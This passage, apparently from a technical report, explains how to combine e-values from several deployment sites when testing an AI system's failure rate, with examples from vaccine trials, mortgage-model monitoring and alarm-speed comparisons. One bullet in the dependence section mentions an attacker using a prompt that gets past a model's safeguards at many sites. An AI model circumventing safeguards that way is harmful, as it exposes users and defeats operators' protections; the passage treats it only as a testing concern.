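Vovk and Wang prove that for any function that turns every set of K sequential e-values into a valid e-value, some rule in this class gives at least as large a result on every input.

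The proof works backwards from the last e-value, e. With the earlier e-values held fixed, the merged result is a function of e, and v is the highest expected result that any valid e could produce. Some straight line of the form v × (1 − b + b × e) lies on or above this function everywhere. Otherwise, some random mix of values of e, averaging at most 1, would give an expected result above v. Replacing the function with the line can only raise the result, and it fixes the last fraction b. As a function of the earlier e-values, v is a valid merging rule, so the same argument applies to each earlier e-value in turn, back to the first.

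Independent e-values allow more combining rules than sequential e-values, which have a fixed order. Vovk and Wang compare independent e-values to cards lying face down, where the tester can choose which card to turn over next based on those already showing. These card-turning strategies don't cover every valid rule. For example, with two independent e-values, it is valid to return 20 if both are at least 10.5, 1 if both are below 10.5 and 0 otherwise, but no card-turning strategy matches this rule on every input. Vovk and Wang leave a full description of the rules for independent e-values as an open problem.

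#### In what sense the product is best

If every e-value is at least 1, no valid rule for combining independent e-values gives a larger result than their product. Vovk and Wang prove this by supposing that some rule gives more than the product at certain values e₁, …, e_K. They apply it to independent e-values that equal e_k with probability 1/e_k and are otherwise zero. These are all nonzero with probability 1/(e₁ × … × e_K), so the rule's expected result would be above 1, which makes it invalid.

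With many sites, however, some e-values will usually be below 1. Ramdas and Wang give an example in which the null is false and each e-value is 4 or 0 with equal probability. The product of ten such e-values has an expected value of 1,024 but is zero with probability 1,023/1,024. If the tester instead bets a third of their money on each e-value, each bet multiplies the money by 2 or 2/3, so it typically grows by about 15% per e-value. The best fraction to bet depends on the distribution of the e-values when the null is false, which the tester usually does not know.

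### Accumulating clinical trials

Whether researchers collect more evidence can depend on the results so far. Medical researchers met this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, and Judith ter Schure and Peter Grünwald named it in *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019). Researchers are more likely to run further trials after a promising first trial than after a disappointing one. A conventional meta-analysis treats the number of trials as fixed, so its stated error rate is wrong.

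*ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bias can go in either direction. A false positive that inspires follow-up trials pushes the pooled estimate upwards. If researchers run more trials only when the first two disagree, a real effect can look too small, because the pooled trials then always include a false negative.

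*Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* points out that the bias affects the series of studies, not the individual study. Once researchers decide to run a second study, its data are an unbiased sample, so its e-value meets the sequential condition of averaging at most 1 under the null, given the first result. Publication bias is different because journals or authors select studies after seeing their results, so the published studies are no longer unbiased samples.

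ter Schure and Grünwald (2025), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, turned this into a method for pooling trials while they are still running. The name stands for "Anytime Live and Leading INterim". It needs no maximum sample size, no schedule of analyses and no central control over when trials stop. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, batches from different studies can alternate, with each new batch multiplying the running total.

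The paper illustrates the method with COVID-19 vaccines. The null is that a vaccine prevents at most 30% of infections, and the bet is that it prevents 50%. In a trial with equal groups, the probability that the next infection is in the vaccine group is 0.41 if efficacy is 30% and one third if it is 50%. Each infection in the vaccine group therefore multiplies the e-value by 0.81, and each one in the placebo group multiplies it by 1.13. The Pfizer/BioNTech trial had 8 infections in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, and multiplying their factors gives an e-value of about 118 million.

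A trial of another mRNA vaccine had 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group, for an e-value of 1.84. Under a conventional test, that trial had failed and used up its error allowance. With e-values, a follow-up trial of the same vaccine would need an e-value of only 10.9 to bring the product of the two to 20.

#### The BCG trials

The first real application was to test whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG protects healthcare workers against COVID-19. More than ten similar trials were under way, and several pooled their results as infections occurred. An open-ended design was useful because nobody could predict the number of infections, which depended on seasons, restrictions and the arrival of other vaccines.

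By the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, the collaboration could conclude from interim data in two trials that BCG had no clinically relevant benefit. This followed a winter wave in South Africa and a surge in the Netherlands once restrictions ended. A 2022 synthesis of seven trials estimated a hazard ratio of 0.98 (where 1 means no effect), with an interval from 0.76 to 1.27. Five of the seven had stopped recruiting early, possibly because the vaccine looked disappointing, but the interval accounts for that.

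*The Impact of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin (BCG) Revaccination on COVID-19 Infection*, a later conventional meta-analysis of nine trials, also found no protection (odds ratio 1.05, interval 0.94 to 1.17). This supports the early conclusion, although the meta-analysis probably includes some of the same trials.

This flexibility makes the intervals wider. The seven-trial interval extends 3.04 standard errors on each side of the estimate. A conventional interval extends 1.96 and would have run from about 0.83 to 1.16. If results cannot influence what happens next, the extra width is wasted. An example from ter Schure and colleagues is a set of five mpox trials that started independently under a common protocol, with no more trials likely. A safety team that fixes its sites and sample sizes in advance, and will analyse the results only once, is in the same position.

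### Monitoring loan models month by month

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied sequential multiplication to deployed models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance and early repayments jump, but the model may still identify which loans are more likely to be repaid early. Xu wanted an alarm that is triggered only if the model gets worse at distinguishing between loans, and not by changes in the overall number of early repayments.

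Xu measures this ability with the calibration slope. At a slope of 1, differences in predicted log-odds between loans match the real differences, and at a slope of 0 the predictions carry no information. The null hypothesis is that the slope is at least 0.646 in every month.

The monthly e-value takes the number of early repayments as given and depends only on which loans were repaid early. Suppose there are two loans, the model gives loan A four times the odds of loan B, and exactly one borrower repays early. The probability that it is A's borrower is 4/5 at a slope of 1 and 2/3 at a slope of 0.5. These probabilities are the same in months of low and high rates, because a change in the overall level of early repayment multiplies both loans' odds by the same factor.

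A bet on a slope of 0.5 against a slope of 1 multiplies the money by 5/6 if the borrower is A's and by 5/3 if the borrower is B's. At a slope of 1, the expected factor is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 5/3 = 1. Xu extends this to thousands of loans and proves that, under the null, each month's e-value averages at most 1 given all earlier months and the current month's count. The monthly e-values are therefore sequential, and under the null their running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

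The data cover 1.3 million US mortgages from Freddie Mac, observed from 1999 to 2025. Each month's test used 20,000 loans. Xu set the boundary of 0.646 using data from 2001 to 2003 and started the products in 2004 or later, so no month was used for both. Some models were retrained every January, while others were not retrained.

From 2004 to 2015, the product reached 20 for one of six models, in May 2007. It stayed below 20 for both models tested from January 2016 to August 2025. Separate monitors of the overall level, which restart every month and lack the 5% limit, raised alarms for all eight models. The number of early repayments often moved away from predictions, but there was rarely strong evidence that a slope had fallen below the boundary.

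The one alarm is evidence that the slope was below 0.646 in at least one month, but not that it was low throughout, and that model's estimated slope over all 12 years was 0.788. A product that stays below 20 is also weak reassurance. For a model frozen in 2015, a different test in the same paper detected a fall in the slope in April 2018, but the estimated slope over the whole test period was still 0.760, well above the boundary. A product that never restarts also shrinks in every good month, so if a fault appears later, the product has to grow back by that much before it can raise the alarm.

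The 5% limit assumes that loans are independent within each month, after accounting for the overall level. A shock to only one region could break this assumption.

To test the claim that an AI system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, a tester could multiply monthly e-values in the same way, but could not take the number of failures as given, because that number is the evidence. Under the null, each month's e-value must average at most 1, even in months when an outage or a change in users shifts the failure rate. The bet from the first section meets this requirement if every trial has a failure probability of at least t under the null, whatever happened before.

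## What is valid when the dependence between sites is unknown?

Sites that run at the same time may not meet the condition for multiplying their e-values, and the tester may be unable to check. A weighted average of the e-values is valid however the sites are related, as long as the tester fixes the weights in advance. Multiplying the e-values can overstate the evidence many times over if the sites tend to succeed or fail together.

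### A shared failure rate is not dependence

Seven clinics that run the same model probably have similar failure rates, but their results can still be independent. Suppose the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 at every clinic, and there is no connection between the clinics' patients. Someone who knew the rate could learn nothing about clinic B's next case from clinic A's log. The log is informative only to someone who doesn't know the rate. An e-value must average at most 1 at each fixed failure rate in the null, so its validity doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the true rate. Because the clinics' results are independent at each fixed rate, the product of their e-values is valid.

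Results are dependent if chance events affect several sites at once, so that the sites would tend to fail together even if everyone knew their failure rates. This can happen in several ways:

- Several sites receive the same inputs, such as a common set of test cases.
- An attacker finds a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and uses it at many sites in the same week.
- The sites rely on the same database or cloud service, and an outage affects them all.
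- One grader, human or automated, judges every site's outcomes and is more lenient on some days than on others.
- A news event or an epidemic changes what users ask everywhere.

A shared grader can also miss failures, which is a separate problem from dependence. If it always misses half of them, a system that fails in 2 of every 1,000 uses appears to fail in only 1. Each site's e-value then measures evidence about the recorded failure rate instead of the true one, and no merging rule can correct that.

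If no site has failed, the logs contain no information about whether failures at different sites would occur together. The tester has to judge this from how the sites operate.

### How dependence inflates a product

For any two e-values,

expected value of E₁ × E₂ = (expected value of E₁) × (expected value of E₂) + covariance of E₁ and E₂.

The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together, and it can push the total above 1. In the extreme case, all seven clinics run the same 500 test cases through the same deterministic model and get identical results. If the model fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, it has a 61% chance of passing all 500. When it does, each clinic has an e-value of 1.57 on the bet q = t/10, and the product is 23. A tester who multiplies will therefore pass this unsafe system 61% of the time instead of at most 5%. The expected value of the product is about 14.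 The average of the seven e-values stays at 1.57, which is correct because the clinics together have only one clinic's worth of evidence.

Partial dependence is easier to study with normally distributed scores. Suppose each site reports a score X with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 if the null is true and m if it is false. The likelihood ratio is

E = exp(mX − m²/2),

which is an e-value with an expected value of exactly 1 under the null. Now let every pair of scores have correlation r. *Gaussian Differentially Private e-values* produces this correlation in its simulations by adding a common random factor to every score, as *Gaussian Differentially Private e-values* (2026) describes it, alongside noise that is separate for each score.

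Write S for the sum of the K scores. The product of the e-values is exp(mS − Km²/2). Under the null, S has a mean of zero. Its variance is K + K(K − 1)r, because each score contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs contributes 2r. For a normal variable with mean zero and variance v, the expected value of exp(mS) is exp(m²v/2). Therefore,

expected value of the product = exp(m²[K + K(K − 1)r]/2 − Km²/2) = exp(m² × r × K(K − 1)/2).

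With ten sites, m = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the exponent is 0.25 × 0.2 × 45 = 2.25, so the product averages about 9.5 instead of 1. The table shows how this average grows with the number of sites, again with m = 0.5.

| Correlation between each pair | 2 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 9.49 | 13,360 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.76 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
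| −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.05 hardly matters between two sites, but twenty sites have 190 pairs, and each adds to the exponent.

*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) derives the general formula, in which each pair of sites can have a different correlation. It also shows that the inflation compounds over time. If each of ten sites with r = 0.2 reports a new score every round, the product averages 9.5 after one round and about 854 after three.

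After one round, the product of ten independent e-values reaches 20 under the null 0.36% of the time. With r = 0.2, it does so 5.4% of the time, just above the 5% limit but far below the 47% bound that Markov's inequality gives for an expected value of 9.5. But a tester who keeps adding rounds until the product reaches 20 will succeed roughly one time in five, even though the null is true. The seven clinics with identical test cases show that even a single look can have a false positive rate far above 5%.

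If the tester knew that r was at most 0.2, dividing the one-round product by 9.5 would make it valid again. More generally, a tester who knows exactly how the sites depend on each other can calculate a likelihood ratio for all the data together. Dubey and Huo warn that calculating the likelihood ratio for each possible value of the shared factor and then averaging the ratios need not give an e-value. The tester has to average the probability of the data over that factor under each hypothesis, then divide one average by the other. For a deployed AI system, nobody is likely to know the dependence well enough to do this.

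### Averages are always valid

Choose weights w₁, …, w_K that are not negative and add up to 1. Expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent, so under the null,

expected value of (w₁E₁ + … + w_K E_K) = w₁ × (expected value of E₁) + … + w_K × (expected value of E_K) ≤ w₁ + … + w_K = 1.

A tester can give more weight to some sites than others, such as those that will run more trials, but has to set the weights before seeing the e-values. Suppose that, under the null, one of two e-values is 2 and the other is 0, and each is equally likely to be the 2. The plain average is always 1, but a tester who puts all the weight on the larger e-value after seeing both gets 2 every time.

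*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives an example of two labs with e-values of 7.3 and 8.7, both below the threshold of 20. If the labs are independent, the e-values can be multiplied to give 63.5, which passes the threshold. If they might have used the same test data, only the average is safe, and it is 8.0.

Averaging is also the natural choice when several analyses use one data set. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) tests whether forecasting systems are overconfident. One check is whether 95% of outcomes fall within the system's 95% prediction intervals, and similar checks apply at other levels. These checks all use the same outcomes, so their results are correlated. A tester can still average the e-values without the multiple-testing correction that several p-values would need.

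Like a product, an average is evidence only against the intersection null, unless the sites share a single failure rate.

### Why no other rule is better

A plain average can never exceed the largest e-value, but no other rule does better without assuming independence. The next section measures how much speed is lost because of this limit.

Vovk and Wang first prove this for symmetric rules, which treat all sites alike. Whenever a valid symmetric rule gives a result above 1, the plain average is at least as large. The proof turns any supposed counterexample into a set of e-values for which the rule fails. Suppose that a rule turns 8, 2 and 2 into 5, although their average is 4. We shuffle the three numbers at random among three sites, then keep them with probability 1/4 and otherwise replace all three with zero. Each site's value has an expected value of 4 × 1/4 = 1, so it is a valid e-value.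 Because the rule is symmetric, it returns 5 whenever the numbers are kept, whatever their order. Its expected value is therefore at least 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, so the rule is not valid.

The same argument works for any e-values whose average, a, is at least 1. Keeping the shuffled values with probability 1/a makes each one a valid e-value, and any symmetric rule that returned more than a would then have an expected value above 1. If the average is below 1, a symmetric rule can return at most 1, which is not evidence.

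This leaves open whether a rule that treats sites differently could beat a weighted average. Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, proves that it could not. For every valid merging rule F, there are non-negative weights w₀, w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1, such that

F(e₁, …, e_K) ≤ w₀ + w₁e₁ + … + w_K e_K

for all possible e-values. The right-hand side is a weighted average in which the constant 1 is an additional input with weight w₀. In betting terms, w₀ is money that the tester keeps. These averages are the only admissible rules, meaning that no other valid rule gives at least as large a result everywhere and a larger one somewhere.

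Wang's proof fixes the distribution of each site's e-value and looks for the dependence between them that makes the expected value of F as large as possible. This is an optimal transport problem. By a duality theorem, the maximum equals the smallest expected value of any sum φ₁(e₁) + … + φ_K(e_K) that is at least as large as F everywhere. Each term involves only one site's e-value, so the dependence between sites does not affect the sum's expected value. A minimax theorem then shows that, apart from an arbitrarily small error, one set of functions φ works for all valid distributions. Each φ must lie below a straight line, and adding the K lines gives the weighted average.

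Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, reaches the same result more directly. Take any list of points (e₁, …, e_K), with probabilities that make each coordinate average 1. Drawing one point at random from the list produces K valid e-values, so the expected value of F over the list is at most 1. Now stretch the lowest possible concave surface over the graph of F. Its height at the point (1, …, 1) is the largest expected value that F can have over such lists, so it is at most 1. A flat plane can rest on the surface at that point and stay above it everywhere else, which gives

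F(e₁, …, e_K) ≤ 1 + w₁(e₁ − 1) + … + w_K(e_K − 1).

No slope w can be negative, because the plane would then fall below zero somewhere, and F never does. When every e-value is zero, the plane's height is 1 minus the sum of the slopes. That height can't be negative either, so the slopes add up to at most 1, and the height is the weight on the constant 1. Unlike Wang's proof, this one also covers rules in which a larger e-value can lower the result.

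To gain more than a weighted average, a tester therefore has to know something about the dependence. Even partial knowledge can help.

### Averaging within clusters and multiplying across them

Suppose three sites use one cloud provider and three others use a different one. The sites in each cluster may fail together, but the two clusters have nothing in common. The first cluster has e-values of 8, 2 and 2, and the second has 10, 4 and 1. The tester averages within each cluster and then multiplies:

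(8 + 2 + 2)/3 × (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 4 × 5 = 20.

Multiplying the two cluster averages is valid because each average is an e-value under any dependence within its cluster, and the two averages are independent. The average of all six e-values is only 4.5. The product of all six is 1,280, but it is valid only under conditions that the sites within a cluster may not meet.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) combines studies of whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Researchers can average e-values from different specifications of one analysis, which use the same data, and multiply e-values from independent studies.

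The clusters must be independent of one another as whole groups. If site A shares a server with site B, and site B shares a grader with site C, then all three belong in one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. A shared automated grader whose errors vary from day to day can link every site in a fleet, in which case there is only one cluster and the combined e-value is a plain average. The operator can sometimes prevent this by giving each cluster its own grader and test cases.

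The tester also has to define the clusters before seeing the e-values. Dubey and Huo allow different merging rules for different groups of sites, as long as each rule is valid and the tester assigns them in advance. Their guarantee does not cover a tester who tries several rules and reports the largest result. Averaging the product with a safer rule does not guarantee a valid e-value either. If the product of ten e-values has an expected value of 9.5 under the null, an equal mix of that product and the plain average has an expected value of about 5.2.

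### Averaging within periods and multiplying across them

Shocks often affect many sites at the same time but do not carry over to the next day or week. A tester can then average the sites' e-values within each period and multiply the averages across periods. Write E_{k,s} for the e-value at site k calculated only from period s. The running evidence is

(average of E_{1,1}, …, E_{K,1}) × (average of E_{1,2}, …, E_{K,2}) × …

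Under the null, each E_{k,s} must have an expected value of at most 1 given the joint past, which is everything that happened at *all* sites before period s. Each period's average then meets the same condition, whatever the dependence within the period. The running product is therefore an e-process, and the tester can stop testing after any period. The weights can also change between periods, as long as they depend only on earlier results.

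The running product of e-values from several sites can be invalid even if each e-value is fair given its own site's past. Suppose site A runs some test cases on Monday and gets an e-value of 2 or 0 with equal probability. Site B runs the same cases on Tuesday and gets the same result. Site B's e-value is fair to someone who has seen only site B's log, but anyone who has seen site A's log already knows what it will be. If only one site runs each day, the running product is 4 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 2, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

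The tester could instead multiply each site's e-values over time and average the running products at the end. This is also valid given the joint past, and *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* uses it to allow any dependence between streams. Which order gives more evidence depends on whether the same site has high e-values in every period, as the table shows for two sites over two periods.

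| Site A's e-values | Site B's e-values | Average within periods, then multiply | Multiply within sites, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 4 | 5.06 | 2 |
| 4, then 4 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 5.06 | 8.13 |

Averaging within periods also reduces the effect of an isolated failure. Suppose seven clinics each run one trial per period, with the bet q = t/10. A failure at one site would divide that site's e-value by ten. If the other six trials are clean, the average for the period is 0.87, so the running product falls by only 13%. The drawback is that seven clean trials in a period raise the product by no more than one clean trial would.

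Time shocks can also make the trials at a single site dependent. Suppose attackers are active on half of all days, chosen at random. On those days a site fails in 2 of every 1,000 uses, and on other days it never fails. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so the null is true. If the site runs 500 trials a day with q = 0, and the tester multiplies the trials' e-values as usual, the e-value for one day averages 1.13 instead of 1. After 20 days, the running product averages about 11.

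The tester can fix this by averaging the factors from all trials within a day and multiplying only across days. Given the earlier days, every trial still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so each daily average is valid. But a day without failures then multiplies the evidence by only 1.001, however many trials it contains, so reaching 20 takes 2,995 clean days. Because full protection against day-long shocks takes so long, the tester has good reason to look for evidence that trials within a day are independent, or to use shorter periods.

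### When negative dependence permits products

Products of e-values are valid without independence if high e-values tend not to occur together. The exact condition, called negative upper orthant dependence, is that for any set of cutoffs, the probability that every e-value exceeds its cutoff is no greater than it would be under independence. This condition is enough because the expected value of a product of non-negative quantities is the joint probability of exceeding the cutoffs, added up over all possible cutoffs. The expected value is therefore also no greater than under independence.

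The condition has to be about high values. The earlier condition, that e-values are rarely all low together, is equivalent for two e-values but not enough for three. Suppose each of three e-values is either 2 or 0. In a quarter of cases all three are 2, and in the rest exactly one is 2, equally likely to be from any of the three sites. They are never all zero, and any two of them are independent. But their product is 8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2.

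*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves that products of e-values are valid under the condition on high values. A tester can also stake a fraction on each e-value, but the fractions must be constants, whereas with sequential e-values they can depend on earlier results. The U-statistic rules, which average the products of smaller groups of e-values, are also valid.

The paper's examples include scores in a round-robin tournament, where one player's win is another's loss. Tests that compare AI models head to head could have the same structure. For normally distributed scores like those above, the condition holds if no pair has a positive correlation. As a result, the expected values in the bottom row of the table of correlations are below 1. But a large fleet can't have a strong negative correlation between every pair of sites. If every pair among ten sites has the same correlation,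 it can't be lower than −1/9.

Deployed sites that share attackers or infrastructure are more likely to have positive than negative dependence, so a tester needs a specific reason to assume negative dependence. Even negative dependence does not justify every method that relies on independence. *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) gives an example with two e-values that are each 2 or 0 with equal probability. If they are independent, capping their sum at 2 lowers its expected value from 2 to 1.5, and a method designed for independent e-values can use that slack. If one e-value is 2 exactly when the other is 0, their sum is always 2, so the cap creates no slack.

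### Gains from shuffling and randomising

Wang's theorem limits what a tester can gain by merging e-values into a new e-value, but not improvements to the next step, when the tester compares the result with 20 to make a decision. Markov's inequality is often loose at that step. *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) tightens it in ways that are never worse than the original and apply to tests that combine dependent e-values.

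One improvement applies when the e-values are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. A tester can then calculate the average of the first e-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and reject the null if *any* of these running averages reaches 20. The chance of a false rejection is still at most 5%. To see why, suppose we start with the average of all K e-values and remove the last one. Given the total, each e-value is equally likely to have been the last, so the expected average of the others equals the average of all K. The same is true at every further removal. In reverse order, the running averages therefore behave like money in a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies.

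Sites are seldom exchangeable, but putting them in random order makes them so. Suppose the e-values are 30, 14 and 1, with an average of 15. The running average reaches the threshold of 20 if 30 comes first, or if 14 comes first and 30 second. This happens in three of the six possible orders, so shuffling gives the tester a 50% chance of rejecting, while the plain average falls short. The order must be random and fixed before anyone sees the e-values, because a tester who could choose it could put 30 first to guarantee rejection.

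The other improvement randomises the threshold. The tester draws a number U evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and rejects if the e-value is at least 20 × U. An e-value of e leads to rejection with probability e/20, or with certainty if e is 20 or more. Under the null, the overall probability of rejection is therefore at most 1/20. For example, an average e-value of 10 leads to rejection half the time.

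Both methods keep the 5% limit under any dependence, but the decision then depends partly on chance. Two reviewers with the same logs could draw different numbers and disagree about whether the system passes, and a developer who fails could be tempted to draw again. A public draw, fixed before testing ends, would prevent the redraw, but it may still be hard to defend releasing a system with an e-value of 10 because of a favourable number. Exchangeability is easier to justify when the analysis already involves randomness, for example when a tester splits one data set at random many times and calculates an e-value from each split. Both methods give a yes-or-no decision. The highest running average is not itself an e-value, so the tester should not multiply it by evidence from elsewhere.

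## How much power does each merging rule lose?

A tester who averages e-values because the sites might fail together needs more trials than one who multiplies them. Suppose five equally busy sites run the same system without a failure, and the tester bets q = 0. The product of their e-values reaches 20 after 599 trials at each site, or 2,995 in total. The average of five equal e-values is the same as the e-value from one site, so it reaches 20 only after 2,995 trials at each site, as many as one site would need alone, or 14,975 in total.

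The product is not always faster, though, because a site with failures can slow it or reduce it to zero while hardly changing the average. The best rule therefore depends on how many sites supply evidence, which the tester rarely knows in advance.

### Growth rates and stopping times

The growth rate, the usual measure of a bet, is based on logarithms because a running e-value is a product of factors, and the logarithms of the factors add up. Ramdas and Wang show that as independent e-values from one distribution accumulate, the probability that their product is above any given threshold approaches 1 if the growth rate is positive and 0 if it is negative.

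The expected stopping time is the average number of trials until the e-value reaches the threshold. If the e-value rises in small steps, this is close to the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate. Take a safe site that fails in 1 in 10,000 uses, with the bet q = t/10. Its growth rate is

0.0001 × log 0.1 + 0.9999 × log(0.9999/0.999) = 0.00067 per trial.

At this rate the e-value nearly doubles every 1,000 trials. The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, and dividing it by 0.00067 gives the 4,470 trials quoted in the first section.

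With five such sites, multiplying the e-values takes about 894 trials per site on average, while averaging them takes roughly 3,800. Averaging does somewhat better than a single site, which takes 4,470, because a failure at one site doesn't change the other four e-values, but it does not add up the sites' evidence.

Growth rates can mislead a tester who has a deadline. For the same site, the bet q = 0 has a growth rate of minus infinity, because a failure will eventually reduce its e-value to zero. But that e-value has a 74% chance of reaching 20 within 2,995 trials, while the bet q = t/10 needs at least 3,327 trials to reach 20. For a tester who can run only 3,000 trials, q = 0 is the better choice.

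### Why staking everything can fail

In the earlier example from Ramdas and Wang, each independent e-value is 4 or 0 with equal probability. As sites are added, the product soon falls to zero, while the average settles near 2 and so does not reach 20.

A tester who stakes a fraction b of the current money on each e-value multiplies the money by 1 + 3b or by 1 − b. The growth rate is

½ log(1 + 3b) + ½ log(1 − b),

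which is highest at b = 1/3. The money then doubles or falls by a third, so the growth rate is ½ log 2 + ½ log(2/3) = ½ log(4/3), or about 0.144 per e-value. At that rate it takes about 21 sites to turn one dollar into twenty.

At b = 2/3, each bet either triples the money or cuts it to a third, and the growth rate is zero. Larger stakes lose money in the long run even though their expected values are higher. At b = 0.9, for example, each bet multiplies the money by 1.9 on average, but one win and one loss together leave 37% of it.

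Ramdas and Wang describe a method for testers who cannot calculate the best stake because they do not know how the e-values behave when the null is false. Before each new e-value, the tester chooses the stake, up to a cap such as one half, that would have produced the most growth on the earlier ones. Ramdas and Wang show that, without the cap, this method matches the long-run growth of the best fixed stake if the e-values are independent, come from one distribution and have a finite growth rate.

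### Alarms when few or many streams are affected

Bharti and colleagues studied how quickly four rules raise an alarm when a tester watches k independent streams. Each observation is a score between −1 and 1, with mean zero if the model works as intended. The tester does not know the size or direction of a fault in advance, so the bets in each stream adapt to its earlier scores.

Three of the four rules were described earlier: the average, the product, and the Bonferroni rule, which compares the largest e-value with k times the usual threshold. The fourth, the half-and-half rule, compares the mean of the average and the product with the usual threshold.

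The table gives upper bounds on the expected stopping time when there are many streams and the error limit α is small. It shows only the dominant terms in k and α, and leaves out constants and the size of the fault.

| Rule | One stream affected | All k streams affected |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | log(1/α) + log k | log(1/α) + log k |
| Average | log(1/α) + log k | log(1/α) |
| Product | log(1/α) + k log k | (1/k) log(1/α) |
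| Half-and-half | log(1/α) + log k | (1/k) log(1/α) |

The product performs badly when only one stream is affected because a betting strategy has to be learned in every stream. In the proof, each stream may lose up to 2 log(4n) from its log e-value after n observations, and these losses add up over all k streams in the product. The average loses at most log k, because the average of k e-values is at least 1/k of the largest one.

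The half-and-half rule reaches 20 by the time either the average or the product reaches 40, so it never stops much later than the faster of the two. Like the product, it may be invalid if sites tend to fail together.

These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that one rule always beats another. The full bound for the product also includes a term for learning that does not shrink as k grows. The 1/k entry applies to very strict error limits, so a tester working at a 5% limit should not expect 250 affected streams to raise an alarm 250 times as fast as one.

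Bharti and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation with 250 streams and a 1% error limit, repeating each setting 1,000 times. Affected streams had a mean score of 0.1 in absolute value. When few streams were affected (the paper gives the share as both 1% and 5%), Bonferroni, the average and the half-and-half rule performed almost identically, while the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps. With 30% affected, all four rules took about 140 to 200 steps to raise an alarm, and the product fell towards zero before climbing steeply. With 75% affected, the product and the half-and-half rule needed about 50 steps or fewer, while Bonferroni and the average took longer.

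The same pattern appeared in an audit of ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images. The audit tested whether the model's predictions were too high or too low on average in any of ten groups of images, such as chest X-rays and breast mammograms. The average error was at least 0.05 in eight groups and about 0.3 in the worst. The product and the half-and-half rule detected the bias fastest. The researchers then corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, so only that group was still biased. In this case, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, the half-and-half rule was nearly as fast, and the product was slower.

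### Safe and unsafe sites in one product

In an alarm, the faulty streams supply the evidence. In a test for safety, the safe sites supply it and the unsafe sites hold it back. Dubey and Huo give exact growth rates for this kind of contest. They consider m independent streams, of which l follow the alternative hypothesis and the other m − l follow the null. Each stream of the first kind adds D to the log e-value per observation on average, and each stream of the second kind subtracts D̄, the null drift. Per round of one observation from every stream, the long-run growth rates are:

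- D for the average,
- lD − (m − l)D̄ for the product,
- lD for a suitable mixture over subsets of the streams.

With the bet q = t/10, a site that fails at t/10 has D = 0.00067, and a site that fails at exactly t has D̄ = 0.0014. One unsafe site failing at t therefore cancels the evidence from about two safe ones. An unsafe site that fails in 2 of every 1,000 uses cancels the evidence from more than five. The table gives the growth in log e-value per 1,000 trials at each of five sites, with the unsafe sites failing at exactly t.

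| Safe sites | Average | Product | Subset mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.80 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −2.87 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −4.94 | 0.67 |

With two or more unsafe sites, the product tends to shrink, so it may never reach 20 however long testing continues.

This is a loss of power for the claim that at least one site is safe. But an operator who reads the product as evidence about the whole fleet has the opposite problem, because unsafe sites do not slow its growth enough. With four safe sites and one at exactly the threshold rate, the product still reaches 20 after an average of about 2,345 trials per site. The subset mixture makes this misreading worse, because it is designed to keep growing regardless of the results at unsafe sites.

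### How a mixture over subsets works

Suppose three independent sites have e-values a, b and c. A tester who knew which sites were safe would multiply only their e-values. Without that knowledge, the tester can split the starting money among all the possible subsets. One version puts a third on single sites, a third on pairs and a third on all three:

mixture = ⅓ × (a + b + c)/3 + ⅓ × (ab + ac + bc)/3 + ⅓ × abc.

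The mixture is a weighted average of the U-statistic rules described earlier, so it is valid for independent sites. For e-values of 10, 10 and 0.1, the average is 6.7, the product is 10, the average of the pairwise products is 34, and the mixture is 16.9.

The mixture achieves the growth rate lD because one of its terms is the product of the e-values from exactly the l safe sites. In the example, the pair ab has a weight of 1/9, so the mixture is always at least ab/9. Dividing by 9 subtracts a fixed 2.2 from the logarithm, which matters less as evidence accumulates. Dubey and Huo prove that, to a first approximation, no valid procedure can reject the intersection null faster than the mixture does as the error limit approaches zero.

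The loss is larger at commonly used thresholds. The next table again uses five sites with equal numbers of trials and the bet q = 0, so any site with a failure has an e-value of zero. It shows how many trials per site are needed for the merged e-value to reach 20, depending on how many sites have had no failures. The mixture gives equal weight to each subset size.

| Rule | Five clean sites | Four clean sites | One clean site |
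|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 599 | never | never |
| Half-and-half | 727 | 3,911 | 5,296 |
| Subset mixture | 806 | 1,418 | 6,212 |
| Average | 2,995 | 3,218 | 4,603 |

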